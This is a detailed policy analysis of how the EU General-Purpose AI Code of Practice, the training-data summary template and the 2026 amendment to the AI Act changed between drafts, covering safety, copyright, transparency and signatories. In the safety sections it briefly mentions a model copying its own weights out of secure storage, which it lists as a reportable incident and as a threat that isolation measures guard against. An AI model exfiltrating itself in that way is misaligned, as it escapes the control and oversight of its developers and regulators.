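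There is a good case for a shorter list. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Biased output is also common in small and old models, so it fits that definition less well than help with a biological weapon does. Testing teams also have limited time, and the final text sets the strictest rules for the four remaining risks. A company must set measurable danger levels for each of them, but may use looser criteria for other risks if such levels are unsuitable.

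But the Act's definition also names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm. Some kinds of bias could meet that definition if they grow as models improve, as the dialect research suggests. The drafters' reliance on other laws has also become harder to defend, because the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, where biased models could do a lot of damage, now won't apply until December 2027.

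Nobody outside the process can say who asked for discrimination to be removed from the list. At least one company, the open-model host Hugging Face, argued for something different in its published comments. Its response to the first draft, *EU AI Act*, warned that effort spent on some of the listed categories would leave too little for work on risks "more grounded in recent evidence".

The final text partly reversed the change, leaving the rules firmer than in the third draft but weaker than in the second. When companies look for systemic risks beyond the four, they must consider five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and describe the process to the AI Office. But each company still decides whether such a risk is systemic. A company that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk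 doesn't have to test for it or bring in outside evaluators.

The partial reversal came after the groups' letter, so the letter may have influenced it. But politicians were also pressing for changes. The letter cites a news headline from 25 March 2025 about EU legislators' "great concern" over the Code. Separating the letter's effect from that of the political pressure would require the drafters' own records.

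### When must a company stop?

Each company writes a safety framework that sets out how it will assess risks and when it will act on them. Under the second draft, a company had to define at least one unacceptable level for each risk and describe when it would not go ahead. The final text contains a direct rule that a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risks are too high, it must take steps such as holding back the model, restricting access or withdrawing it.

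Each company still chooses its own danger levels. The second draft called for levels that were comparable between companies where possible, but the final text does not. Two developers could therefore set very different levels for the same biological capability, and both could comply if they justified their choices.

The timetable also became looser. The second draft called for assessments before a company used a model internally and at set points during training, such as each two- to four-fold increase in the effective computing power used. The final text requires lighter tests at points the company chooses, and a full assessment before release. This matters because a developer may use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access. After release, companies must repeat the full assessment when there are major changes and, with some exceptions, at least every six months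 for their most capable models.

The drafters' notes explain only the earlier changes. Some commenters had found the scope of the framework unclear, so the second draft spelled out its contents. The drafters also wrote that they wanted to avoid an "overly fixed process" for a fast-moving technology.

The second draft dropped one requirement after an objection to the first. The first draft required the report that companies send the AI Office on each model to match the one they used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents said that this was onerous and that company lawyers might start vetting staff before they could research a risk. Under the second draft, companies would instead give the reasoning that justified the decision. The objection was sensible, because the rule would defeat its purpose if it discouraged staff from looking for risks. But the change makes it harder for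 the AI Office to check whether the reasons it receives are the ones the company acted on.

### Outside testing

Commenters disagreed most clearly about outside testing. According to the drafters' notes in the second draft, some wanted stricter requirements than in the first draft, while others wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers said there were too few qualified assessors and that the work might be unnecessary. They also feared that the measure would in effect require official approval before release.

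The drafters partly accommodated them. The second draft required an outside assessment of a risk only when the company could not show that its new model was no riskier than those already on the EU market, or when it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. Companies could disagree with the assessors' conclusions, as long as they said so in their report.

The third draft dropped this concession and required outside assessment unless the company could show that the model was safe enough. The final text keeps that rule and defines the exception more precisely. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an older reference model on up-to-date tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know the reference model well, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model. A company may also go without outside testers if it searched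 early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The provision has two weaknesses. First, a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, provided there are no other reasons to think it unsafe. Second, the final text requires outside model evaluations, whereas the third draft referred to outside "systemic risk assessments", which are broader and include such evaluations. The provision is "strengthened" compared with the second draft but somewhat "narrowed" compared with the third.

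The rules for testing after release also became firmer. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the same exception. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An indicator in the second draft had allowed 60 days. The drafters reported that few respondents had objected to testing after release, which made this provision easier to extend.

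### Serious incidents

The AI Act tells providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the second draft did not turn that into a number of days. Respondents were positive about the commitment but asked what counted as an incident and how to report one. The final text sets deadlines, which run from the time the company learns that its model was involved and apply except in exceptional circumstances:

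- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft.

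The rules on reporting incidents protect fundamental rights better than the list of risks does. The second draft told companies to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, and its examples left out breaches of rights. Companies now have a separate deadline for reporting such breaches. A company could therefore decide in advance that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but still have to report a serious case of it.

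Specific deadlines provide the clarity respondents had asked for, but the change is poor evidence that either side won. Both sides could have wanted it, since a company also benefits from knowing when it is late.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its own safety policy. The second draft committed companies with more than 50 employees to confidential reporting channels and protection from dismissal, demotion or harassment. These duties came from an existing EU directive. The drafters said various stakeholders had asked them to repeat the directive's main points. The third draft replaced these commitments with a shorter promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks.

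In the final text, companies promise only to promote "a healthy risk culture". The text lists examples of such a culture, including not retaliating against whistleblowers and telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy each year. The directive still applies, but Soder and Prović point out that it probably would not protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based.

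The drafters gave no reason for this change. It is surprising because, in the statement published with the final text, they named whistleblower protection as a gap in the law and urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. They also mentioned "challenging legal constraints" on their work in general. One plausible explanation is that lawyers doubted whether a code about providers' duties could create employment protections that the Act does not contain. Industry pressure is another possibility, but no published comment establishes it.

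### Security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Commenters on the first draft asked for more concrete security measures, and the drafters chose SL3, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. SL3 is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders, but not hostile states. The second draft encouraged companies to aim higher if they expected attacks by states, and the drafters wrote that they anticipated feedback on the choice of SL3.

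The third draft kept SL3 "or equivalent" as the minimum. The final text lets each company define its own goal, but that goal must cover insiders and outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure already in place. That is close to what SL3 was designed to stop, so the final text largely keeps the minimum even though it no longer names SL3.

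Other parts became narrower:

- **What to protect.** The earlier drafts also covered secrets about how a company trains its models. The detailed measures in the final text concentrate on the weights.
- **Outside reviews.** The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. Companies now need outside reviews only if they lack the expertise themselves.
- **Exempt models.** A model doesn't need this protection if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from it.

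The drafters also added precautions against the model itself, such as running it in an isolated environment so it cannot copy its weights elsewhere.

### Public disclosure

The commitment to publish safety documents is the clearest case of the text being weakened in line with a provider request. Providers complained that publishing their model reports was too burdensome and went beyond what the Act required. In the notes to the second draft, the drafters cited this feedback as their reason for easing the commitment. The new text let providers remove sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do society little good. It also let them publish a model card, which many already produced, instead of a summary of the report.

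The third draft went further, requiring publication only "where necessary" to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the final text, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" for the same purpose. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as no riskier than an older one. A company can therefore publish nothing at first if it thinks publication is unnecessary, and the AI Office would have to challenge that decision.

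The requirements for disclosure to the AI Office were weakened much less. Companies must still give the office their full frameworks and model reports, and may redact the reports only where national security laws require it. Providers had worried that submitting a report before release would become a request for permission, so the second draft clarified that reports were due only at release. The final text lets companies acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they promptly send an interim version explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The regulator can therefore examine a company's reasoning in detail, but independent researchers who might spot a mistake in it may see only a summary.

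## What happened to copyright and transparency in the EU codes?

Between the second draft and the final text of the EU Code of Practice, the drafters removed the checks on datasets that developers obtain from others and made publishing a copyright policy optional. But they asked developers for firmer promises to respect opt-outs and act on complaints. The transparency chapter kept its structure, though companies no longer have to record some details, such as emissions from training.

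Copyright, unlike safety, sets two organised industries against each other. Like AI developers, publishers, record companies and film studios are well funded and have their own lawyers and lobbyists trying to change the text. *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, attributes the Code's two-month delay partly to the difficulty of satisfying both sides.

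### The copyright chapter

Training a model involves copying huge numbers of works. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has opted out, which is called a rights reservation. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, but it does not list the signals that count. The best-known signal is robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which pages to leave alone.

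The final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) has five measures, down from eleven in the second draft. Much of the reduction came from merging measures. The labels below compare the final text with the second draft, as they did for safety.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
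| Robots.txt | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey | Kept |
| Other opt-out signals | Best efforts | Best efforts | Best efforts | Obey, if standardised or generally agreed | Strengthened and narrowed |
| Datasets from others | Reasonable checks | Assurances and sample checks | Ask whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure | Dropped |
| Infringing output | Reasonable measures | Best efforts against overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation | Proportionate safeguards | Kept |
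| Summary of copyright policy | No measure | Publish | Encouraged to publish | Encouraged to publish | Made optional |
| Information about crawlers | Publish | Publish | Help rights holders obtain it | Publish, with automatic updates | Kept |
| Complaints | Encouraged to accept | Accept, about use of works | Accept, about breaches of the Code | Act on them, about breaches of the Code | Narrowed and strengthened |

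### Which opt-out signals count?

Robots.txt works for people who control a website, but it is much less useful to a musician whose songs are on a streaming service, because the service controls that file. Rights holders therefore wanted developers to obey other signals too, such as a marker stored inside a music or image file.

The first three drafts included only a "best efforts" commitment on these other signals. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, describes the dispute in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The chair argued that robots.txt was the only international standard, so the Code could not require full compliance with anything else. COMMUNIA and the rights holders both wanted a full commitment to any standard that emerged later. The final text omitted the words "best efforts", and COMMUNIA wrote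 that the experts had "finally answered our calls".

The timing fits that account, but the drafters also had a legal reason to make the change. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* had pointed out that the directive's rule is absolute. A developer that tried hard but missed a valid opt-out could therefore follow the third draft and still break copyright law.

The firmer promise also covers only signals that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely adopted by rights holders and generally agreed on in EU-level talks. Developers take part in those talks, so they can delay agreement on a signal they dislike. Even a new version of robots.txt counts only if the body that maintains the standard shows that AI companies and content providers can implement it.

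The rule on piracy sites changed in the same way. The second draft called for reasonable measures to avoid crawling "widely known" piracy websites. The final text has an outright commitment not to crawl them, but it covers only sites that a court or public authority in the European Economic Area has recognised as persistent commercial infringers. It therefore excludes a notorious new site that no authority has dealt with, which the second draft would have covered.

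The drafters had already weakened a protection for websites that opt out. In the first draft, a developer with its own search engine had to ensure that blocking its AI crawler did not make a site harder to find. From the second draft onwards, the Code only encouraged this. A newspaper that depends on search traffic might hesitate to opt out without that protection.

### Datasets obtained from others

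The drafters first strengthened the copyright checks on other people's datasets, then weakened them and finally removed them. Under the first draft, a developer had to make reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract for a dataset. Under the second, developers would seek assurances from the supplier of a private dataset and consider whether these were plausible. They would examine random samples if the assurances were insufficient, or if the dataset was public and came with none.

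*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Copyright Section* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) required much less of developers, who only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. According to COMMUNIA, the chair raised the possibility of dropping even this at the last full meeting of participants, because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. The final text does not include the measure.

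Every side criticized the measure, but not everyone necessarily wanted it removed. A developer might have thought the checks were too much work, while a publisher might have thought they were too weak to be worth having. Removing the measure gives the developer what it wants and leaves the publisher worse off, yet officials could truthfully write in their summary that both had objected.

This leaves a large gap. Developers promise to obey robots.txt when they crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them, but they make no promise about how the data was collected when they download someone else's archive. The final text makes clear that copyright law still applies to such data, so a rights holder can sue, but only after discovering that the developer used the archive.

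### Infringing output

A model can reproduce parts of its training data, especially if it has overfitted, meaning it has matched that data too closely. The drafters tried a different solution to this problem in each version.

The first draft encouraged developers to avoid overfitting and to make business customers promise to prevent repeated output that was identical or recognisably similar to protected works. COMMUNIA (2024) objected that passing on this obligation had no legal basis and could affect legitimate uses. A filter that blocks anything resembling a famous character, for example, might also block a lawful parody. AI companies also criticised the idea. The second draft removed the customers' promise and required developers to make their best efforts to avoid overfitting.

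Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that large providers then complained that "overfitting" was too vague and that a model needs some of it to perform properly. The third draft replaced the term with a measure against memorising copyrighted content. This is one of the clearest matches in the copyright chapter between an industry complaint and a change of wording. The reference to memorisation was later dropped too. According to COMMUNIA, the chair said it was a technical term with no legal definition.

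The final text requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. The label is "kept" because developers still have to work on the problem, but this is a close call. The new wording lets each developer choose its method and argue about how much effort is proportionate, but it covers any infringing reproduction, while the third draft covered only repeated infringement. The final text also requires developers of open-source models to warn users against infringing uses, whereas the third draft exempted them from the equivalent duty.

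### Publication and complaints

The second draft committed developers to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, and the third only encouraged them to do so. No published comment establishes why. Protecting trade secrets doesn't fully explain the change, because the second draft already let companies protect confidential information.

The third draft also weakened the rule on crawlers. It let developers take "reasonable measures" to help affected rights holders obtain the crawlers' names and settings, instead of publishing them. The final text commits developers to making this information public and to offering automatic notifications when it changes. COMMUNIA wrote that the final version kept the third draft's approach and dropped all public disclosure commitments, which is correct for the policy summary but not for crawlers.

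The rules on complaints changed in a similar way. Under the second draft, a photographer could complain that a developer had trained a model on her pictures without permission. Since the third draft, she can complain only that the developer has broken a commitment in the Code, for example by ignoring robots.txt. But the final text requires developers to act on such complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. Earlier drafts did not include this requirement, and the second exempted small firms from having to accept complaints.

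### Do opposing industries make a text more stable?

The copyright chapter changed more than one would expect if each industry could block changes that the other wanted. Of the seven provisions in the table, only the duty to obey robots.txt survived all four versions with little change. That duty probably lasted because a written technical standard already existed. The two industries did not agree on it, since rights holders thought robots.txt inadequate.

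Another possibility is that drafters use vague wording to satisfy both sides. The rule on infringing output fits this, since the drafters replaced two technical terms with a reference to "appropriate" safeguards. But other provisions became more precise. For example, a developer can check whether a court has recognised a website as a piracy site much more easily than whether the site is "widely known" as one.

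The conflict seems to have led the drafters to rely on decisions made elsewhere. They could write a firm rule where a standards body or a court had already answered a question, but they left the choice of new opt-out signals to future talks and the legality of training to the courts. The final text states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law" on copyright. This statement reassures rights holders, who did not want the Code to become a defence in court, but it makes signing less valuable to developers.

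Organised opposition may still have helped rights holders. Between the third draft and the final text, they gained firmer rules on opt-outs, piracy sites, crawler information and complaints, and lost only one whole measure, on datasets. Advocates of whistleblower protection lost ground over the same period. This one comparison is not enough to establish that money or organisation explains the difference, because the AI Act itself requires a copyright policy, and the drafters may have had no clear legal basis for employment rules.

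### The transparency chapter

The transparency chapter covers information that developers keep on file for regulators and for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The AI Office and national authorities can request the information for supervision. Downstream providers receive a smaller set so that they can use the model properly and meet their own duties. Open-source developers are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

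*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Section* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) replaced a long table of requirements with a form. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), kept the form but made it optional, so a company may record the information in another format as long as nothing is missing.

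| Information or duty | Second draft | Final text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, a measure of model size | Exact total for authorities and downstream providers | Exact total for the AI Office, a range for the others | Narrowed |
| People who create or label training data | Names of the firms employing them, locations and numbers | Methods and resources | Narrowed |
| Share of data from each source | Required | No entry | Dropped |
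| Environmental cost of training | Energy use, energy sources and emissions | Energy use | Narrowed |
| Test results | All tests and results | No entry in the form | Dropped for models without systemic risk |
| Acceptable use policy | Must contain set elements | A link, or a statement that there is none | Made optional |
| Extra information for downstream providers | No deadline | Normally within 14 days | Strengthened |

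The second draft would have had developers tell the authorities which crawlers they used to collect training data. The final form omits this item, but the separate public summary of training data includes it, so the item was not dropped.

The drafters also limited access to the information. In the second draft, national authorities could request it directly. They now have to go through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. An authority investigating a hiring tool could still obtain information about the model behind it, but would have to explain why it needed each item.

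All four versions encouraged companies to consider publishing these documents, but none required it or gave the public a right to see them. Comparing only the first and final texts would therefore show no weakening on this point.

The final version shortened the time companies must keep old versions of the documents. In the third draft, they had to keep them until ten years after withdrawing the model from the market. Now the ten years start when the model is released. For a model on sale for six years, this cuts the total from 16 years to ten.

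Many of these cuts brought the Code closer to the legal minimum. For example, the Act requires information about energy consumption, but the drafters had added the entries for emissions and energy sources. According to Wolters Kluwer, large providers had argued that the Code should clarify the Act instead of adding obligations. Legal caution and industry pressure would therefore have produced many of the same edits.

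Legal caution does not explain why the form leaves out test results, because the Act requires every provider except exempt open-source developers to document its testing process and results. The Code's safety chapter covers tests of the most advanced models, but a company with a less capable model could complete the whole form without recording any results. It would still have to keep those records to comply with the Act.

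### The public summary of training data

The Commission wrote the template for the AI Act's public summary of training data separately from the Code. The survey on the Code's first draft explicitly excluded the subject, as the copy published by COMMUNIA (2024) shows.

The European Commission first consulted on the template between July and September 2024 and received over 430 responses. It then presented a preliminary approach to participants in the Code, 111 of whom commented, including developers, rights holders' organisations and academics. It published the final template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code.

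The main dispute was over how much detail developers should disclose about their training data. Rights holders wanted to know which works a developer had used, because a novelist cannot enforce her rights without knowing whether her books were among them. Trade associations such as BSA replied that the template for these disclosures should protect trade secrets.

The Commission rejected disclosure of individual works, on the grounds that this would go beyond the "summary" required by the Act. It adopted different levels of detail for different sources:

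- **Public datasets.** Developers must name the large ones and describe the others.
- **Licensed data.** Developers disclose very little, because the rights holders already know about their own contracts.
- **Other private datasets.** Developers name them only if they are already publicly known or the developer is willing to reveal them. Otherwise, a general description is enough.
- **Scraped websites.** Developers describe their crawlers, the period of collection and the type of content. They also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content they took from each. Smaller firms list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
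- **User data and synthetic data.** Developers give limited information about data from their own users. They also name any general-purpose models on the EU market that generated training data.

The list of domain names helps large publishers, which can look for their own websites, more than it helps individuals. If a developer scraped a million domains, it would list 100,000 of them, and an illustrator's small personal site would probably not be among them. If she posts her drawings on a large platform, the platform's name may appear, but that won't tell her whether the developer used her work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about unlisted domains.

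Developers also don't disclose how much of their data came from each source, and they report the total amount of text, images or other material only within three very broad ranges. This keeps rivals from copying the mix of data, but readers can't tell whether a named dataset supplied half the text or a tiny fraction.

Private datasets are the weakest point in both the template and the Code. Suppose a developer buys a collection of e-books from a data broker. The Code no longer calls for the developer to check how the broker got them, and the template requires it to name the collection only if the collection's existence is already publicly known. The AI Office could still ask how the developer obtained the rights to the data, but it does not check whether developers used particular works, so an author would have difficulty finding out whether their book was used.

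The template mostly kept the duty in the Act, because the Act asked for a summary that was comprehensive but not technically detailed. No full earlier template is available, so it is hard to tell whether anything was removed because of developers' comments. The template is closer to developers' position on individual works and to rights holders' position on websites.

Providers have been slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The paper also presents 242 measures for judging whether a summary is clear, complete and useful to someone trying to exercise their rights.

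Some companies that had not published summaries may not have broken the law, because models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duty already applied to newer models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026. Some developers used the template. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for example, covers its Apertus model and was in version 1.5 by July 2026.

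### Who signed the Code?

Many large providers indicated before the Code was finished that they would not sign it, according to Wolters Kluwer. Most of the leading Western developers signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law and requirements that exposed trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe.

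Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Both companies still have to comply with the Act.

xAI's choice is striking because the safety chapter is by far the longest and most demanding. Companies evidently consider more than the amount of paperwork when deciding whether to accept a rule. Copyright rules can expose a developer to claims from millions of rights holders over models it has already trained, while the safety chapter mainly affects its dealings with a regulator.

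Developers may have gained some influence over the text by threatening not to sign, but the copyright chapter is poor evidence of this. Several of its commitments became firmer after the third draft, when the Commission was trying hardest to attract signatories. The Commission offered leniency instead. Slaughter and May reported its statement that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not immediately fulfil every commitment. *Final AI Code of Practice published*, a response from Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, called for close monitoring of how companies implemented the Code.

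### The code on marking and labelling

The second voluntary code supports a different set of transparency duties in the AI Act, some of which the 2026 amendment delayed. Companies that make generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can recognise it, for example with a hidden watermark. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must tell viewers that the content is artificial. A similar duty applies to some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The drafters divided the work between two groups, one for marking and one for visible labels.

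The first draft of the transparency code, published in December 2025, called for marking AI-generated content with several techniques at once, because each has weaknesses. For instance, an image file's metadata disappears when somebody takes a screenshot.

Marking does not raise the same conflict over trade secrets as the training-data summary, because a label reveals nothing about how a company trained its model. For the same reason, it does little to settle the copyright dispute. A photographer who sees a picture labelled as artificial still can't tell whether the model was trained on her work.

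### The 2026 review of EU copyright law

The Code could not change copyright law. In 2026 the Commission began considering whether to change it, with a call for evidence that closed on 25 June and drew 432 responses. *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, used a language model to sort the responses by respondent and position. Open Future warns that its counts are approximate. It also has a stake in the outcome, since it proposed a levy on AI companies in its own response.

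Rights holders sent 241 responses and the technology industry sent 33. Libraries, researchers and open-knowledge groups sent 65, and individual citizens sent 23. In the consultation on the US AI Action Plan, by contrast, individuals worried about copyright wrote most of the comments. European artists may be just as worried, but a technical call for evidence about a directive attracts mainly professional organisations.

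In 19 of the 33 technology submissions, respondents wanted the text-and-data-mining exception left as it is, and in nine they wanted it clarified. Meta asked for the opt-out to be abolished. Rights holders overwhelmingly wanted to restrict the exception but disagreed about how. Of the 105 respondents that wanted a stronger opt-out, 95 were rights holders. In another 72 submissions, many from the audiovisual sector and organisations that collect royalties, respondents wanted to remove generative AI from the exception, so that developers would need a licence.

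The technology industry's position is easier to defend, even though fewer submissions support it. If the Commission does nothing, those behind the 19 submissions get what they asked for. Rights holders need to agree among themselves on what a new law should contain, and they need the Commission to propose it and Parliament and the governments to agree on it. To count a decision to leave the exception alone as industry influence, a study would have to show that the Commission would otherwise have changed it.

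The review also shows that the Code settled little. In 151 submissions, respondents from all sides considered the current system of opt-out signals broken. Robots.txt had the most endorsements, at 34, but rights holders also criticized it more than any other standard. Two newer standards had 14 and 13, and nearly all the support for the one with 13 came from technology companies. The Code's commitment to obey "generally agreed" signals will have little effect while rights holders and technology companies support different ones.

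Disclosure of individual works had much broader support. It appeared in 185 submissions, 172 of them from rights holders. Only 13 submissions backed the technology industry's preference for general summaries. Many large rights holders also wanted a legal presumption that a developer had used their works if it failed to disclose enough. The developer would then have to prove it had not used them.

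These numbers show how strongly rights holders feel, but disclosure would be a harder compromise than Open Future suggests. The Commission had rejected the same demand a year earlier, when it wrote the template, and would have to reverse that decision.

Some developers have changed what they ask for. Mistral, which in 2023 opposed disclosing training data, later proposed a levy on commercial AI revenue to pay for works used in the main stage of training, with licences for some later uses. Creators could then be paid without proving that a model had used a particular work. Only seven of the 432 submissions supported such a levy, while 125 preferred that rights holders negotiate licences directly with developers.

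## Did the EU rules survive after adoption?

The first revision of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the law largely intact but gave companies 12 to 16 more months to comply with its most demanding rules, the duties for high-risk systems. It also softened several smaller duties and added two bans. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

An omnibus is a bill that amends existing laws in many places at once. The European Commission has proposed around a dozen since February 2025 to reduce burdens on business (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

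### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act came into force. The governments agreed on their position on 13 March 2026. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) reports that Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but COBALT reports that it was delayed because they disagreed about AI inside products covered by their own safety laws.

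The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) replaced the March position with the agreed text on 16 June, and the governments approved it on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

This timetable favoured a delay. If negotiators had failed to agree by 2 August, the duties would have applied without the technical standards companies were waiting for. The association DIGITALEUROPE complained of "artificial time pressure" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). It wanted lawmakers to deal with the deadline first and then assess whether the Act worked.

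### Whom did the Commission consult?

The Commission held several consultations in 2025, but they all closed before it published any legal text. The Commission's proposal lists three spring consultations on AI strategy, cybersecurity and data, which included questions about simplification and drew 718 responses in total. A four-week call for evidence in September and October drew 513 responses, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms drew 106. The Commission also held "reality check" meetings about companies' experience with the rules. Fudan University cites lobbying watchdogs and research institutions that found industry representatives were a large majority at five such meetings.

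The Commission reported broad support for simpler rules and some disagreement about particular measures. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected this reasoning and accused the Commission of using "simplification" to weaken protections. The Commission's position is hard to defend on the delay, because there were obvious alternatives, such as postponing only the duties that depended on missing standards.

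In January 2026, after the proposal appeared, the EU's data protection authorities supported reducing paperwork but opposed some of the cuts. In February, 21 member states sent written comments on a compromise text, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

### What changed?

| Provision | 2024 law | Commission's proposal | Final text | Change from 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | From 2 December 2027 | Delayed |
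| High-risk duties, systems inside products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | From 2 August 2028 | Delayed |
| Registration of exempted systems | Required | Not required | Required, with a shorter form | Narrowed |
| AI literacy | Companies ensure that staff have enough | Governments encourage companies | Companies support it, with no guaranteed level | Narrowed |
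| Relief for smaller firms | Small and medium-sized firms | Extended to "small mid-caps" | Extended, with limits | Narrowed |
| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Existing systems by 2 February 2027 | Existing systems by 2 December 2026 | Delayed |
| Supervision of general-purpose models | AI Office | AI Office, plus more systems built on them | The same, with exceptions and detailed powers | Kept |
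| AI-made intimate images and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Strengthened |

A company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, even though its use is on the Act's list, must still register it in an EU database. The Commission called this a disproportionate burden and wanted to abolish it. The data protection authorities replied that abolition would reduce accountability and could encourage companies to claim the exemption too often. The governments restored the duty in March, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps it but removes two items from the form, including the company's summary of why the system is exempt. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will learn less about the company's reasons.

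The same authorities objected to looser rules on using sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to detect bias. The 2024 law allowed this where "strictly necessary", the proposal changed the wording to "necessary", and the final law restored "strictly necessary". The timing and wording suggest that the authorities influenced the result, but lawmakers may have preferred to keep what they had agreed two years earlier.

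The German industry association KIBV (2026) welcomed the plan to relieve companies of their AI literacy duty. Lawmakers instead kept a weaker version, which requires companies to take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. A company that provides suitable training can therefore comply even if some employees learn little from it.

Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the legal definition of a small or medium-sized firm but are not yet large. They can now use simplified technical documentation and have a lower ceiling on some fines. The Commission also wanted the lower ceiling to apply to fines for banned practices, but the final law excludes those fines.

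**Marking.** Developers who release a generative AI system on or after 2 August 2026 must mark its output as AI-generated from the start. Developers of systems already on the market by then got four extra months. The Commission had proposed six, and Parliament wanted three.

The Commission was already the only supervisor of general-purpose models. The amendment also has its AI Office supervise most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If a developer offers a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office now supervises both the model and the chatbot. National authorities generally still supervise chatbots that an unrelated firm builds on the model, and AI used in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

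The proposal left the AI Office's powers over these systems to a later act. The final law spells out those powers, which include inspecting premises, ordering access to systems and imposing fines. The label is "kept" because the companies' own duties are the same in both.

### Changes that were not in the proposal

The ban on intimate images came from the positions that the governments and Parliament adopted in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fudan University links it to growing concern about such images, including a Commission investigation in January into the social network X and its AI system, Grok.

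One of the two bans covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed to make either kind of material. It also may not sell a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. Users break the law if they use a system to make the material, even if the system is legal.

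Negotiators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which favoured manufacturers. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but software that only improves a machine's energy efficiency now falls outside the definition unless its failure would endanger people.

They also removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. If those requirements are as strict as the Act's, the duties are "delayed", but if they are weaker, the duties are also "narrowed".

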